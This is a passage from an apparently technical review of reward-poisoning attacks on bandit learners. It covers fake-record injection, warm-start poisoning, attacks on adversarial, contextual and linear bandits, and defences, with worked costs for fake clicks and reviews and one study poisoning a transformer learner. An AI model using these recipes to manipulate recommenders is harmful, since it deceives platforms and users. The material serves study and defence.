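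In theory, an attacker who sees the choice is harder for the learner to handle. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, study learners that know an upper limit C on the total change to the rewards. Against attackers who see the choice first, they prove a regret bound of order (K/gap) log T + KC, where the gap is between the two best arms. They conclude that there is an "intrinsic separation" between this problem and the one with weak attackers, who do not see the choice first.

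Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, measured the value of a different kind of observation, the learner's past behaviour. They mainly studied a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that learns which arm is best from the earlier choices and rewards in its input. They also attacked standard bandit algorithms.

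Each problem lasted 500 rounds and had five arms, with expected rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1 and a noise level of 0.3. The attacker tried to minimise the learner's true reward and had no target arm. He could alter a random 10%, 20% or 40% of the rewards.

Both kinds of attacker saw the arm the learner had just chosen. The non-adaptive attacker added a fixed amount to each arm's reward. The adaptive attacker was itself a transformer that used the learner's earlier choices and their true rewards to set each change. Both had a budget of 3, a soft limit on the Euclidean norm of the average changes to the five arms' rewards.

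The next table shows the learner's total regret under attackers trained against Thompson sampling. The values are means over ten runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Learner | Share of rewards altered | Adaptive attacker | Non-adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 10% | 91.0 ± 29.3 | 27.4 ± 1.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 20% | 91.6 ± 35.0 | 51.8 ± 3.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 40% | 104.2 ± 26.7 | 94.3 ± 4.8 |
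| UCB | 10% | 94.0 ± 27.2 | 29.2 ± 1.1 |
| UCB | 20% | 92.4 ± 30.9 | 49.4 ± 1.9 |
| UCB | 40% | 103.9 ± 28.4 | 87.8 ± 4.4 |

Without an attack, the regret was 9.1 for Thompson sampling and 16.0 for UCB. Choosing arms at random would give about 167.

When the attacker could alter 10% of the rewards, using the history more than tripled the regret of both algorithms. At 40%, the intervals overlap, so using the history made no clear difference. The larger budget probably explains this. Changing a tenth of an arm's rewards by a fixed 3 shifts its recorded average by about 0.3, which is often too little to make a poor arm look best. Changing 40% of them shifts the average by about 1.2, which is more than any possible gap between two arms, so the attacker has little left to gain from the history.

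History still mattered at 40% against a transformer that Sasnauskas and colleagues had trained to withstand fixed changes. The transformer's regret was 22.8 ± 1.6 under a non-adaptive attacker and 88.1 ± 20.0 under an adaptive one, with both attackers trained against this type of learner.

The intervals for the adaptive attackers are wide, so their success varied a lot between runs. The two kinds of attacker differed in form as well as in access to the history, since one was a neural network and the other a list of five numbers. Both saw the current choice, so these results don't measure how much less effective an attacker is without seeing it.

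## Attacks by fake records, during use and before launch

The attackers described so far change the feedback that real visitors give, or the article those visitors see. On the news site, this requires access to the site's own systems. A rival publisher doesn't have that access, so he can't delete a reader's click, but he can add fake records by opening accounts, writing reviews and running scripts that load pages.

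*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* models an attacker who adds fake records to the learner's data. Each record consists of an arm and a reward that the system accepts, such as "article 1, no click". The learner treats the record as real, so it updates the arm's average, adds one to the arm's count and advances by one round. The attacker can add records for any arm at any time, regardless of which arm the learner has just chosen.

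The paper measures the attacker's effort mainly by the number of fake records. Success has its usual meaning, except that only genuine rounds count towards the target's share. The paper also adds up how far each fake reward lies from the arm's expected reward, to compare the attack with those that alter real rewards.

### Diluting a good average

Because the attacker can't remove article 1's clicks, he has to dilute them. Suppose 288 visitors have seen article 1 and 259 have clicked, an average of 0.9. If he adds 360 fake visits without a click, the average drops to 0.4. In general, to lower an average from m to a, he needs (m − a)/(a − f) fake records for every genuine one, where each fake record has the lowest possible reward, f.

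The paper's learner is the version of UCB that Jun and colleagues attacked, which has a bonus of 3σ√(log t/n). With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 rounds, the bonus for an article with 648 records never exceeds 0.2. Article 1's score therefore stays below 0.6, the true click rate of article 2, and UCB very probably won't show article 1 again.

The attacker has to act early. If the site had already shown article 1 to 50,000 visitors, the same 360 fake records would only lower its average from 0.9 to 0.894.

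The number of fake records needed also depends on how far the target average is above the lowest possible reward. Suppose a restaurant averages 4.5 stars on a scale from one to five. Lowering its average to 3 stars takes three fake one-star reviews for every four genuine reviews, while lowering it to 1.2 stars takes more than sixteen for every genuine one.

### How long an arm stays suppressed

The suppression lemma gives a time before which UCB will not return to an arm. The attacker chooses a margin δ₀ and lowers the arm's average to at most

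average of the target − 2β(N_target) − 3σδ₀,

where β is the same error allowance as in Jun and colleagues' attack. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB then leaves the arm alone until at least round exp(Nδ₀²), where N is the number of records the arm has, fake ones included.

The proof uses the same reasoning as Jun and colleagues' extra margin against UCB, with a margin of 3σδ₀. While UCB does not pull the arm, the arm's bonus, 3σ√(log t/N), grows, but it offsets the margin only when it reaches 3σδ₀, at round exp(Nδ₀²).

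With δ₀ = 0.2, an arm with 288 records stays suppressed until about round 100,000. With twice as many records, it stays suppressed until about round 10 billion, so a single well-timed batch can suppress an arm for the whole life of the system.

The one-time attack follows directly from the lemma. The attacker waits until an arm has (log T)/δ₀² records, then adds enough records at the floor to bring its average down to the required level. The number of fake records and the number of the learner's genuine pulls of the other arms are then both of order log T per arm. The attacker can mix in rewards above the floor to make the batch look more natural, but then needs more fake records.

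### Why the guarantee is hard to meet with clicks

The theorem for the one-time attack assumes that the reward floor is more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀ below the target's expected reward. With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, 3β(1) is about 5.4, so no system with rewards between 0 and 1 can meet this condition. The paper also allows a weaker condition, which requires only that the target's average reward minus 2β(N_target) be above the floor by some fixed amount when the attacker adds the records.

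Even this is difficult on the news site. By the time UCB has shown article 1 to 288 visitors, it has shown article 2 to only about 50. The allowance 2β(50) is about 0.72, more than article 2's click rate. The required average for article 1 is therefore negative, and no number of visits without a click can produce it. If the attacker waits for more data on article 2, article 1 collects genuine showings much faster. By the paper's formulas, he would need tens of thousands of fake records in a run of 100,000 rounds.

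An attacker who knows that article 2's click rate is 0.6 needs only about 360 fake records. Even a rough estimate of the rate helps a great deal. After 50 showings, the standard error of article 2's average is about 0.07, so its true rate is probably above 0.45. An attacker who accepts the risk that it is lower needs about 630 fake records. The number in the guarantee is large mostly because β has to cover every arm and every round at once.

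### Small batches

A sudden wave of bad reviews may alert the operator, so the paper also describes a periodic attack. The attacker adds at most f fake records per arm at a time, and adds the next batch before UCB returns to the arm. The total number of fake records is the same as in the one-time attack.

The waiting-time formula works only if the first batch already pushes the arm's average below the target's. Because it squares the difference between the two averages, it gives the same waiting time whichever is higher. On the news site, a batch of ten fake visits lowers article 1's average from 0.9 to about 0.87, still far above article 2's 0.6. UCB would go on showing article 1, and every genuine click would undo part of the attack. The attacker would have to add the early batches almost without a pause, so they would not be spread out as intended.

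### Tests on simulated learners

The paper tests the attacks on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Each film's share of positive ratings serves as its expected reward, and the target is the least popular film. In runs of a million records, both the one-time and the periodic attack, with batches of ten, made UCB choose the target 99.68% of the time. Almost all of the remaining 0.32% comes from the 346 genuine showings that each of the other nine films gets before the attack on it starts.

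In a control test, the attacker added the same fake records at random times, and UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time. Many of those records presumably arrived after the better films had collected so much genuine data that a few hundred bad ratings made no difference.

Thompson sampling appeared even easier to mislead in a test where an average of 17.65 fake records, about two per competing arm, made it choose the target 99.99% of the time in a million rounds. But this result doesn't show that about 18 fake visits could control a news site's recommendations. The rewards in the test had a noise level of only 0.05, a tenth of the usual value for clicks, and the attack's formula required the competing arms' averages to fall below −1.7, which is impossible with clicks.

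### Learners that keep exploring, and feedback from elsewhere

The paper extends the method to any learner that pulls an arm only a limited number of further times once that arm's average is below the best one. These learners include UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. The attacker has to add enough fake records to outweigh the later pulls as well as the earlier ones. Suppose ε-greedy has shown article 1 to 100 visitors and will show it to another 100 in random trials. An attacker who knows both click rates needs just over 100 fake visits, or about one for every two genuine ones.

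This calculation assumes that an arm gets genuine feedback only when the learner chooses it. On many platforms that isn't true, since people also rate restaurants they found by themselves. If 100 such diners a day give a restaurant an average of 4.5 stars, keeping its average below that of a target restaurant with 3 stars takes about 75 fake one-star reviews a day. According to the paper, if this independent feedback grows in proportion to T, the number of fake records may have to as well.

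### What the attacker has to know during use

To carry out the one-time attack as written, the attacker needs to know every arm's running average and number of records, as well as the reward floor, the horizon, the noise level and the algorithm. He doesn't need to know the arms' expected rewards or how the arms rank in advance, because he treats every arm except the target the same way. However, the target's expected reward must be far enough above the floor, and the closer it is to the floor, the larger the attack must be.

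The attacker uses the count to decide when to act. An attacker who can't see it could instead act as early as possible, before the learner has collected much genuine feedback.

### Fake records in the starting log

Many learners start with a log of earlier choices and rewards, called a warm start. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, the attacker adds fake records to this log before launch and can do nothing afterwards. This attacker knows the clean log, the algorithm, the reward range and T, which here includes the log. The attack is again measured by the number of fake records. Liu and Shroff's offline attacker instead edits rewards already in the log.

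The attack succeeds only if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner chooses the target in every round after launch, which is a stricter standard than usual.

When the target is clearly above the floor, the attack is similar to the one during use. The attacker adds records at the floor for every other arm and only one favourable record for the target. This takes on the order of K(log T)/ε² fake records, where ε is the margin by which the attacker can be sure the target exceeds the floor.

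### Why a target near the floor needs false clicks

Suppose the attacker wants to promote an article that nobody clicks on. Fake visits can't push the other articles' averages below 0, and UCB adds a bonus to each average. The target's average is also 0, and its bonus soon becomes tiny because UCB shows it so often. UCB will therefore return to the other articles unless the attacker supplies enough fake records to give each of them nearly as many as the target.

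He can avoid this by adding false clicks for the target. If its score stays at a height ρ above the floor, another article needs only enough records to keep its bonus below ρ. In the worst case, the genuine visits after launch bring the target no clicks at all, so the attacker must add enough false clicks in advance to keep its average at ρ until the end. To leading order, the two parts of the attack require

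- Tρ/R false records at the highest reward for the target, where R is the width of the reward range, and
- 9σ²(K − 1)(log T)/ρ² records at the floor for the other arms together.

A higher ρ makes the first part more expensive and the second cheaper. The total is lowest when ρ³ = 18Rσ²(K − 1)(log T)/T. At that point the target gets two thirds of the fake records. The total is

Λ = 3 × (9σ²(K − 1)T² log T/(4R²))^(1/3),

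which grows like T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3).

The table applies these formulas to ten articles with clicks as rewards, so that R = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Rounds T | Height ρ | False clicks for the target | Fake visits without a click, other nine articles | Total | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.167 | 16,700 | 8,350 | 25,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 82,400 | 41,200 | 124,000 | 12% |
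| 10,000,000 | 0.040 | 403,000 | 201,000 | 604,000 | 6% |

With a million rounds, the attacker needs about 124,000 fake records. Each competing article gets about 4,600 fake visits without a click, and the target gets more than 82,000 fake clicks. The paper's full formula, which includes the smaller terms, gives about 126,000 records. The share of fake records tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, as the usual definition of success requires, but it is still 6% at ten million rounds.

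### The matching lower bound

No attack of this kind can succeed against UCB with substantially fewer fake records. If the target is close enough to the floor, then with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/T, any attack that makes UCB choose the target in every round after launch needs at least (1 − o(1))Λ fake records. Any attack that uses close to this minimum must also put about two thirds of its fake records on the target.

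The proof considers the last round, where UCB chooses the target, so every other arm must have a lower score. By then, the genuine feedback has diluted the false clicks, which limits the target's score. The other arms' averages are at or above the floor, so their bonuses must be small, which requires many records. Like Zuo's lower bounds, this bound applies to an attacker who knows every expected reward exactly.

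The result assumes that the clean log contains only a few records per arm. More clean data makes an arm's average harder to shift but also shrinks the arm's bonus, and the paper does not determine the combined effect.

### The value of knowing the target's click rate

Knowing the target's expected reward reduces the number of fake visits needed much more when the target is well above the floor. In the earlier example of ten articles and a million rounds, an attacker who knows that the target's click rate is at least 0.5 can set ρ to 0.5 without adding false clicks. Each of the other nine articles then needs about 124 fake visits, for a total of about 1,100 instead of 124,000.

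The attacker can't get this information from a small clean log. With five records for the target article, the error allowance 2β is about 1.97, so the lower estimate of the article's click rate is always 0. The attack then treats even a popular article as if nobody clicked on it.

The clean log also helps the attacker little with the other articles. If he knows only that it contains five records per article, he can assume that all five are clicks. With a million rounds, this adds at most about 1,000 fake records to the 126,000. He doesn't need the ordering either, but he does need to know the algorithm, because the formulas depend on how quickly the learner stops exploring.

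The paper's formula for Thompson sampling with normally distributed beliefs gives about 161,000 fake records for the same problem, again with two thirds on the target. Its formula for ε-greedy with an exploration rate of K/t gives about 31,000, with half on the target, if the attacker writes the entire log. Against ε-greedy, the attacker only has to outweigh the rewards that random trials might bring. The paper has no matching lower bounds for these two algorithms.

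### The test with *Glitter*

The main experiment uses a larger MovieLens collection and counts ratings of four stars or more as a reward of 1. The target is the film *Glitter*, which has 11 positive ratings out of 669, or 1.6%. Its competitors are the films with the most ratings, and the clean log contains five records per film.

UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every run and for every number of films and rounds tested. As T grew, the number of fake records approached Λ, and with ten films the target's share approached two thirds.

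For comparison, the paper simulated the overwriting attack of Rangi and colleagues, which requires much more access. After a million rounds, UCB was still choosing films other than the target almost half the time. UCB takes more than 100,000 rounds to distinguish a target at 1.6% from a single film that always returns 0. The observation-free attack of Xu and colleagues has a similar problem, and its formula gives no answer for a target exactly at the floor.

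An attacker who adds fake records has much less access than one who overwrites rewards, but can do better when the target arm's true rewards are near the lowest possible value. The first attacker can add fake high rewards for the target, though this takes a very large number of fake records, while the second leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

### What an outsider can find out

Someone outside the company can often see some of the information these attacks use. How much depends mainly on what the learner uses as a reward.

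| Information | Learner rewarded by public star ratings | Learner rewarded by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward floor | One star | No click |
| Running averages | Usually shown beside each item | Hidden |
| Records per arm | Number of ratings, usually shown | Hidden |
| Ordering | Follows from the averages | Only hints, such as which item the site shows most often |
| Algorithm and horizon | Hidden | Hidden |

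If a restaurant app feeds its public ratings into a bandit learner, those ratings give an outsider most of the information needed for the one-time attack. But the outsider may not know whether the app does this, because the operator might instead reward the learner for bookings, revenue or return visits and only display the ratings.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, used public information to track the ratings, reviews, sales ranks, advertising and prices of Amazon products. Such data can suggest a ranking of products, but the learner's ranking may differ. Suppose a shop has shown one product 100,000 times and sold 1,000, and another 5,000 times and sold 200. The first has the better sales rank, but the second sells four times as often per showing. If the learner's reward is a purchase, the second product has the higher expected reward.

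Neither fake-record attack uses an ordering, so a wrong one does not affect them. A wrong guess about what the learner counts as reward does more harm to the attack. If the learner counts purchases, thousands of false ratings might affect it only indirectly, by influencing shoppers.

Both papers assume that the attacker can choose any arm, which suits reviews better than clicks. A reviewer can usually choose which restaurant to rate, but a script that loads the news site sees whichever article the learner has picked, so the attacker can't just create 360 visits to article 1. If his scripts always click on article 2 and never on article 1, they have to make up more than 23% of the visits to both articles before article 2 appears better. As with any attack that raises the target's average, he must then keep the scripts running, so the number of fake visits grows in proportion to T and the attack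 fails by the usual standard.

### The trade in fake reviews

There is plenty of evidence that outsiders add fake records in practice. He et al. found that sellers of a wide range of Amazon products bought reviews through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The seller typically refunds the product's price after the buyer posts a five-star review. He et al. used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that the manipulation had a large effect on sales.

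The increase in ratings was short-lived. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. He and colleagues conclude that the sellers using fake reviews mostly had low-quality products. The fall in ratings is consistent with dilution, in which fake reviews count for less in the average as genuine ones arrive.

In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) describes a market for fake reviews that is still active on Amazon and Google Maps. Sellers recruit reviewers on social media, and specialised websites coordinate people or bots. According to Osborne, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has opened several investigations. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining how Amazon uses reviews and ratings in its marketing, and whether it has a business interest in leaving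 fake reviews up. The Bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

The platforms' own figures suggest that such attempts are common. Amazon reports that it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025, and that its legal actions led to the closure of more than 100 websites involved in fake reviews and scams. The review site Trustpilot (2026) removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of all reviews submitted, up from 4.5 million, or 7%, in 2024. It attributes the rise to growth and better detection. These figures exclude any fakes that the companies missed.

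*Beyond Reward Suppression* presents its two-thirds result as reflecting this market, where sellers mostly praise their own products instead of attacking their rivals. The result matches the market only loosely, because it applies only to targets near the reward floor, whereas He and colleagues found that many products with high average ratings also bought reviews. The paper explains the market better with its more general point that a favourable review helps a product against all its competitors, while a bad review harms only one. Favourable reviews also persuade shoppers directly, whatever algorithm the shop uses.

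The scale also differs. In the example with a million rounds, the target needs about 82,000 false records. If each were a purchased review of a $30 product, refunding the reviewers alone would cost about $2.5 million. Scripted false clicks would cost far less, but the attacker would have to get them into the starting log.

Both papers on fake records test simulated learners on synthetic or MovieLens data, so neither reports an attack on a deployed bandit learner. The studies of fake reviews document manipulation of real platforms, but they don't show that a bandit algorithm learned from the false reviews.

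## When rewards change over time or arms share information

In the attacks described so far, each arm has a fixed expected reward, and altering one arm's rewards doesn't change the learner's estimates of the others. On a real news site, however, readers' interests shift during the day and differ from person to person, and a click on one article is evidence about similar ones.

### Rewards that follow no fixed distribution

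In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. There are no expected rewards, so regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the single arm that would have earned the most over all rounds.

Arms can be ordered by total reward, but nobody can be sure of the order until the end. Suppose a breaking story would get clicks from 90% of the first 40,000 visitors and 5% of the next 60,000, while a recipe would get clicks from 40% throughout. The recipe finishes ahead, 40,000 clicks to 39,000, but the breaking story leads until about visitor 97,000, so an attacker who ranked the two by clicks so far would be wrong for almost the whole run.

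The attacker in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* needs no ordering. He doesn't know the rewards in advance or the learner's algorithm, but he sees each chosen arm and its reward. The learner's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^α, and the attacker knows an upper limit on α. For EXP3, α is ½. The paper uses losses, defined as 1 minus the reward, so a loss of 1 is the lowest possible reward.

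In the paper's easy setting, the target's reward is at least some constant ρ in every round. The attacker uses the overwriting attack of Rangi and colleagues, which records a reward of 0 for every arm except the target. Their argument still applies because the learner's regret guarantee holds for every reward sequence fixed in advance, including one in which the other arms earn nothing. The guarantee limits regret to MT^α, where M is a constant, and each choice of another arm adds at least ρ to the regret. The learner therefore chooses other arms at most MT^α/ρ times, and the total change to the rewards is also at most MT^α/ρ.

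Clicks don't meet this condition, because one visitor who ignores the target gives it a reward of 0. Rangi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the target's average reward, which works when the rewards come from a fixed distribution.

In the general setting, where the target may earn nothing, the attacker also sets a minimum of t^(−b) for the target's recorded reward in round t and raises any lower reward to that level. With b = ¼, the minimum is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000.

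The choice of b involves a trade-off:

- The target always leads by at least T^(−b), so the learner chooses other arms at most on the order of T^α/T^(−b) = T^(α+b) times.
- Raising the target's rewards costs at most about T^(1−b)/(1−b) in total.

The two grow at the same rate when b = (1 − α)/2. The total change is then of order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) against EXP3. The attacker needs to know the limit on α to choose b but doesn't need to know T.

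### A lower bound when the learner is unknown

The paper also proves that an attacker who wants to succeed against every learner with regret of order T^α must, in some cases, change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α. The proof uses a version of EXP3 that learns slowly. When it chooses an arm and records a loss, the probability of choosing that arm falls by at most η times the loss, where η is the learning rate.

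Suppose EXP3 starts by choosing each of K arms with probability 1/K, and one of the arms the attacker wants to suppress always has a true loss of zero. All the loss recorded for that arm then comes from the attacker, who has to add a total of about 1/(Kη) to bring its probability close to 0. With η of order T^(−α), this total is of order T^α. For two arms, a million rounds and η = 0.001, it is about 500.

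This argument doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so seeing every reward in advance would not help against this learner. Knowing the algorithm could still greatly reduce the corruption needed if the learner stopped pulling poor arms sooner. In the easy setting, the bound matches the growth rate of the attack. In the general setting, the paper leaves a gap between T^α and T^((1+α)/2).

### Tests on EXP3 and a robust variant

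The experiments use two arms with constant true rewards. The non-target arm's reward is 1, and the target's is 0.5 in the easy test and 0 in the general one. ExpRb is a version of EXP3 designed to withstand a total change of up to Φ, and its operator has to set Φ in advance. The table shows averages over ten runs of a million rounds each, with b = ¼ in the general test.

| Learner | Target chosen, easy test | Total change, easy test | Target chosen, general test | Total change, general test |
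|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = T^0.5 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = T^0.7 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, Φ = T^0.9 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Without an attack, EXP3 chose the target in 1.5% of rounds in the easy test and 0.8% in the general one.

The results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee, because the attacker exceeded Φ every time, even at its largest value, T^0.9, which is about 251,000. The last row doesn't show a useful defence. Choosing at random between two arms would also give 50.7%, and for that row ExpRb's regret bound, of order KΦ log T, is larger than the number of rounds.

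Even a guarantee of low regret may not stop this attacker. If two products would earn the same number of clicks, a shop that always shows one of them has no regret, but the seller of the other gets no customers.

### Readers with different tastes

The ordering of articles can also depend on the reader, so a sports report may be the best article for one reader and the worst for another. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees the context, a list of numbers that describes the reader. Each article has its own list of weights, and its expected reward is the sum of the reader's numbers, each multiplied by the matching weight.

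*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon et al., 2020) describes an attack that replaces the reward of every non-target article with random noise that averages 0. The paper assumes that the target's expected reward is above 0 for every reader, so the target becomes the best article for all of them. The attacker has to know how noisy the rewards are, but not the expected rewards or how any reader ranks the articles. On a site that records clicks, the attacker could instead record no click for every non-target article.

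The altered rewards come from a fixed distribution, so the proof covers any learner with sublinear regret. For LinUCB, a form of UCB that estimates the weights by regression, the bound on how often other articles are shown grows with the square of log T, although the paper's summary calls the cost logarithmic. The attack relies on every reader having some chance of clicking on the target article, because for readers who never click on it, it looks no better than the other articles.

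Garcelon and colleagues also adapt ACE, the attack of Liu and Shroff. They note that it has no general guarantee of success because the rewards it produces change over time, but it worked in their experiments. Over a million rounds on simulated data, the four learners they tested chose the target more than 99.4% of the time under ACE and more than 97.8% under the noise attack. On the Jester joke ratings and MovieLens data, the learners chose the target more than 94% of the time on average under both attacks. The lowest rate was about 77%, for a contextual form of Thompson sampling under the noise attack.

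### When all arms share the same weights

In Garcelon and colleagues' model, an altered reward for one article affects only that article's weights. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies the opposite arrangement, in which each arm has its own features and all arms share one list of weights. (Huazheng Wang is not the Wang of *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*.) A false reward for one arm therefore changes the learner's estimates for the others, and some targets become impossible to promote with only a small total change to the rewards.

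Suppose the news site describes each article by two numerical features. The first is positive for sport and negative for politics, and the second measures headline prominence. The true weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so readers click more on sport and on prominent headlines. Article 1 has features (0.3, 0.9), which gives a click rate of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9. Article 2, the target, has features (0, 0.75) and a click rate of 0.6.

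Article 3 could be either a short sports item with features (0.1, 0.3) or a political article with features (−0.5, 0.75). Its click rate is 0.3 in both cases, so the expected rewards of all the articles, and therefore their ordering, are the same. But the attacker can promote article 2 with little total change to the rewards only if article 3 is the sports item.

### The condition

Wang and colleagues call a problem attackable if, against every learner with sublinear regret, there is an attack that succeeds in the usual sense. They show that this depends on whether the attacker can find a false list of weights with three properties:

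- The target's expected reward is the same as under the true weights.
- The target's expected reward is higher than that of every other arm.
- The list of weights, treated as a vector, has a length of at most 1, the limit they assume for the true weights.

The first property limits how much the attacker has to change rewards overall, because he never has to alter the target's. The problem is attackable if and only if he can give the target a positive lead under these conditions.

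On the news site, the second weight has to remain 0.8, because article 2's rate is 0.75 times that weight. The attacker can choose only the first weight, z, and the length limit keeps it between −0.6 and 0.6. The rates then appear to be:

| Article | Features | True rate | Rate with first weight z | Rate with z = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.72 + 0.3z | 0.54 |
| 2, the target | (0, 0.75) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
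| 3, sports item | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.24 + 0.1z | 0.18 |
| 3, political article | (−0.5, 0.75) | 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5z | 0.9 |

To put article 1 behind the target, the attacker has to make sport look unpopular by pushing z below −0.4. The sports item falls as well, so at z = −0.6 the target leads by 0.06 and the problem is attackable.

Making sport look unpopular also makes politics look popular. The political article stays behind the target only if z is above 0, but z must also be below −0.4, so no value works. The best compromise is z = −0.15, where article 1 and the political article both appear to have a rate of 0.675. The target's largest possible lead is −0.075, so the problem isn't attackable.

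No other false weights would help. Mixing the features of article 1 and the political article in a ratio of five to three gives (0, 0.84), which is 1.125 times the features of article 2. Under any weights, the same mix of those two articles' estimated rates is therefore 1.125 times article 2's estimated rate. If article 2's estimated rate is above 0, at least one of the other two must look better. False clicks that raise article 2's estimated rate also raise the mix in the same proportion.

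### Why the condition decides the outcome

When the condition holds, the attacker replaces the other arms' rewards with values that match the false weights, plus some noise. The learner then faces an ordinary linear bandit in which the target is best, so its regret guarantee limits how often it chooses any other arm.

Wang and colleagues also show that when the condition fails, no attack can succeed against LinUCB by changing the rewards only a little in total. If one did, LinUCB would choose the target almost all the time and receive mostly true rewards for it, so its estimate of the target's reward would be accurate. The target's bonus would be smaller than the other arms' because LinUCB had chosen it far more often, so the target could have the highest score only if its estimated reward was also the highest. LinUCB's estimated weights would then satisfy the condition, which contradicts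 the assumption that no such weights exist.

The learner is protected because it uses the features. If the site used ordinary UCB, which keeps a separate average for each article, the attacker could overwrite the rewards of articles 1 and 3 with 0 and succeed in both cases.

The condition depends on the target's expected reward but not on any other arm's, so the result would be the same if article 1 had a true rate of 0.7 instead of 0.9. However, the attacker has to know every arm's features, which none of the attacks on ordinary bandits required.

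### Testing the condition during the attack

Wang and colleagues' two-stage attack is for an attacker who knows the features but not the true weights. On the site with the sports item and 100,000 visitors, it works like this:

1. The attacker looks for any weights that make the target best, ignoring its true rate. The largest lead comes from weights of about −0.95 and 0.32, which give article 2 a rate of 0.24 and the other two a rate of 0.
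2. For the first √T rounds, about 316, he makes all rewards match these weights, including the target's. LinUCB soon shows mostly article 2, and he averages its true rewards.
3. He checks the condition using this average. If the largest lead isn't above 0, he stops.
4. Otherwise, he calculates new false weights and alters only the other articles' rewards from then on. The first time LinUCB shows article 2 in this stage, he also corrects its earlier rewards, all in one record.

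The test can give the wrong answer because the average is an estimate. Under the length limit, this site is attackable if article 2's rate is below about 0.67. After 316 showings, the standard error is about 0.028, so an attacker would wrongly stop about once in 200 attempts.

Step 4 is harder to carry out on a real site. The attacker may have to add back as many as about 115 clicks in a single record, and a system that accepts only 0 or 1 would reject that value.

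Against LinUCB, the total change and the number of times the learner chooses other arms are both of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues also attack Robust Phase Elimination, a linear bandit algorithm designed to tolerate altered rewards. Against this algorithm, the first stage must be shorter, T^(2/5) rounds, and the total change is of order T^(4/5). In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the attack worked on both learners. It required a larger total change than the version with known weights, mostly because the attacker alters nearly every reward in the first stage.

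*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to reinforcement learning, where each choice also affects the situations the learner meets later. With one step per episode, the result reduces to that of Wang and colleagues. The paper proves the result for an attacker who knows the whole environment, but supports its attack for an unknown environment only with experiments.

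### When the attacker has to know which option ranks highest

Arms can also share information because they have parts in common. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose a combination of parts in each round, such as the roads that make up a route, and see a result for each part. The attacker gives every part outside the target combination the worst possible value. The amount of tampering counts as small only if it grows more slowly than T and doesn't grow exponentially with the number of parts.

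Changing only the rivals' rewards can fail when the target has more parts than they do. Suppose a learner looks for the fastest route and each road takes between 0 and 1 hour. The target route has three roads that take 0.8 hours each, or 2.4 hours in total. A rival route with two other roads can appear to take at most 2 hours, so the attacker can't make the target look faster without also changing the target's times.

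In one of their examples, an attacker who knows the expected rewards can succeed cheaply and one who doesn't cannot. With five pairs of parts and convenient numbers, the learner can choose from:

- five pairs, one with an expected reward of 1.9 and four with 1.7;
- a fixed option that always pays 1.8 and has no parts the attacker can alter;
- a bundle that contains one part from every pair and has an expected reward of 5.4.

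The attacker would accept any of the five pairs as the target. If he knows which one is worth 1.9, he sets all parts outside it to 0. The bundle then drops to 1.8 and the learner settles on the pair. He only needs to know that this pair ranks above the fixed option, not the exact values. If he targets one of the other four pairs, the fixed option beats it and the attack fails.

Finding the right pair by trial and error takes the attacker many rounds. To make the learner try one pair, he has to make the parts that the other pairs share with the bundle look bad, or the learner will choose the bundle. Before the learner will try the next pair, he has to make that pair's part look good again, which requires the learner to choose the bundle many times. Those rounds also add to the records of the remaining parts, which makes them harder to change later. With these numbers, each further pair takes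 roughly ten times as many rounds as the one before. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the effort needed for the search against a combinatorial version of UCB grows exponentially with the number of pairs. The attacker can still pick a pair at random, but with five pairs he has only a one in five chance of being right.

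## Defences and what they assume about the attacker

A defence can assume that the attacker lacks information, can change only a limited amount, or cannot reach some of the rewards. The first assumption gives the least protection, because a strong attacker who replaces rewards with the lowest possible value needs no information that a site could plausibly hide.

### Hiding information

The news site can hide its logs, its running averages and its choice of algorithm. This makes attacks harder for attackers with less access, though it doesn't stop a strong attacker from overwriting rewards. In the earlier example based on *Beyond Reward Suppression*, an attacker who adds fake records before launch needs more than a hundred times as many if he can't rule out that the target's click rate is close to zero. Hiding the algorithm also helps, because by the paper's formulas an attack on Thompson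 sampling needs about five times as many fake records as one on ε-greedy, and an attacker who doesn't know which one the site uses has to prepare for the larger number. Secrecy also hampers an attacker who adds fake records during use, because he needs the current averages and counts.

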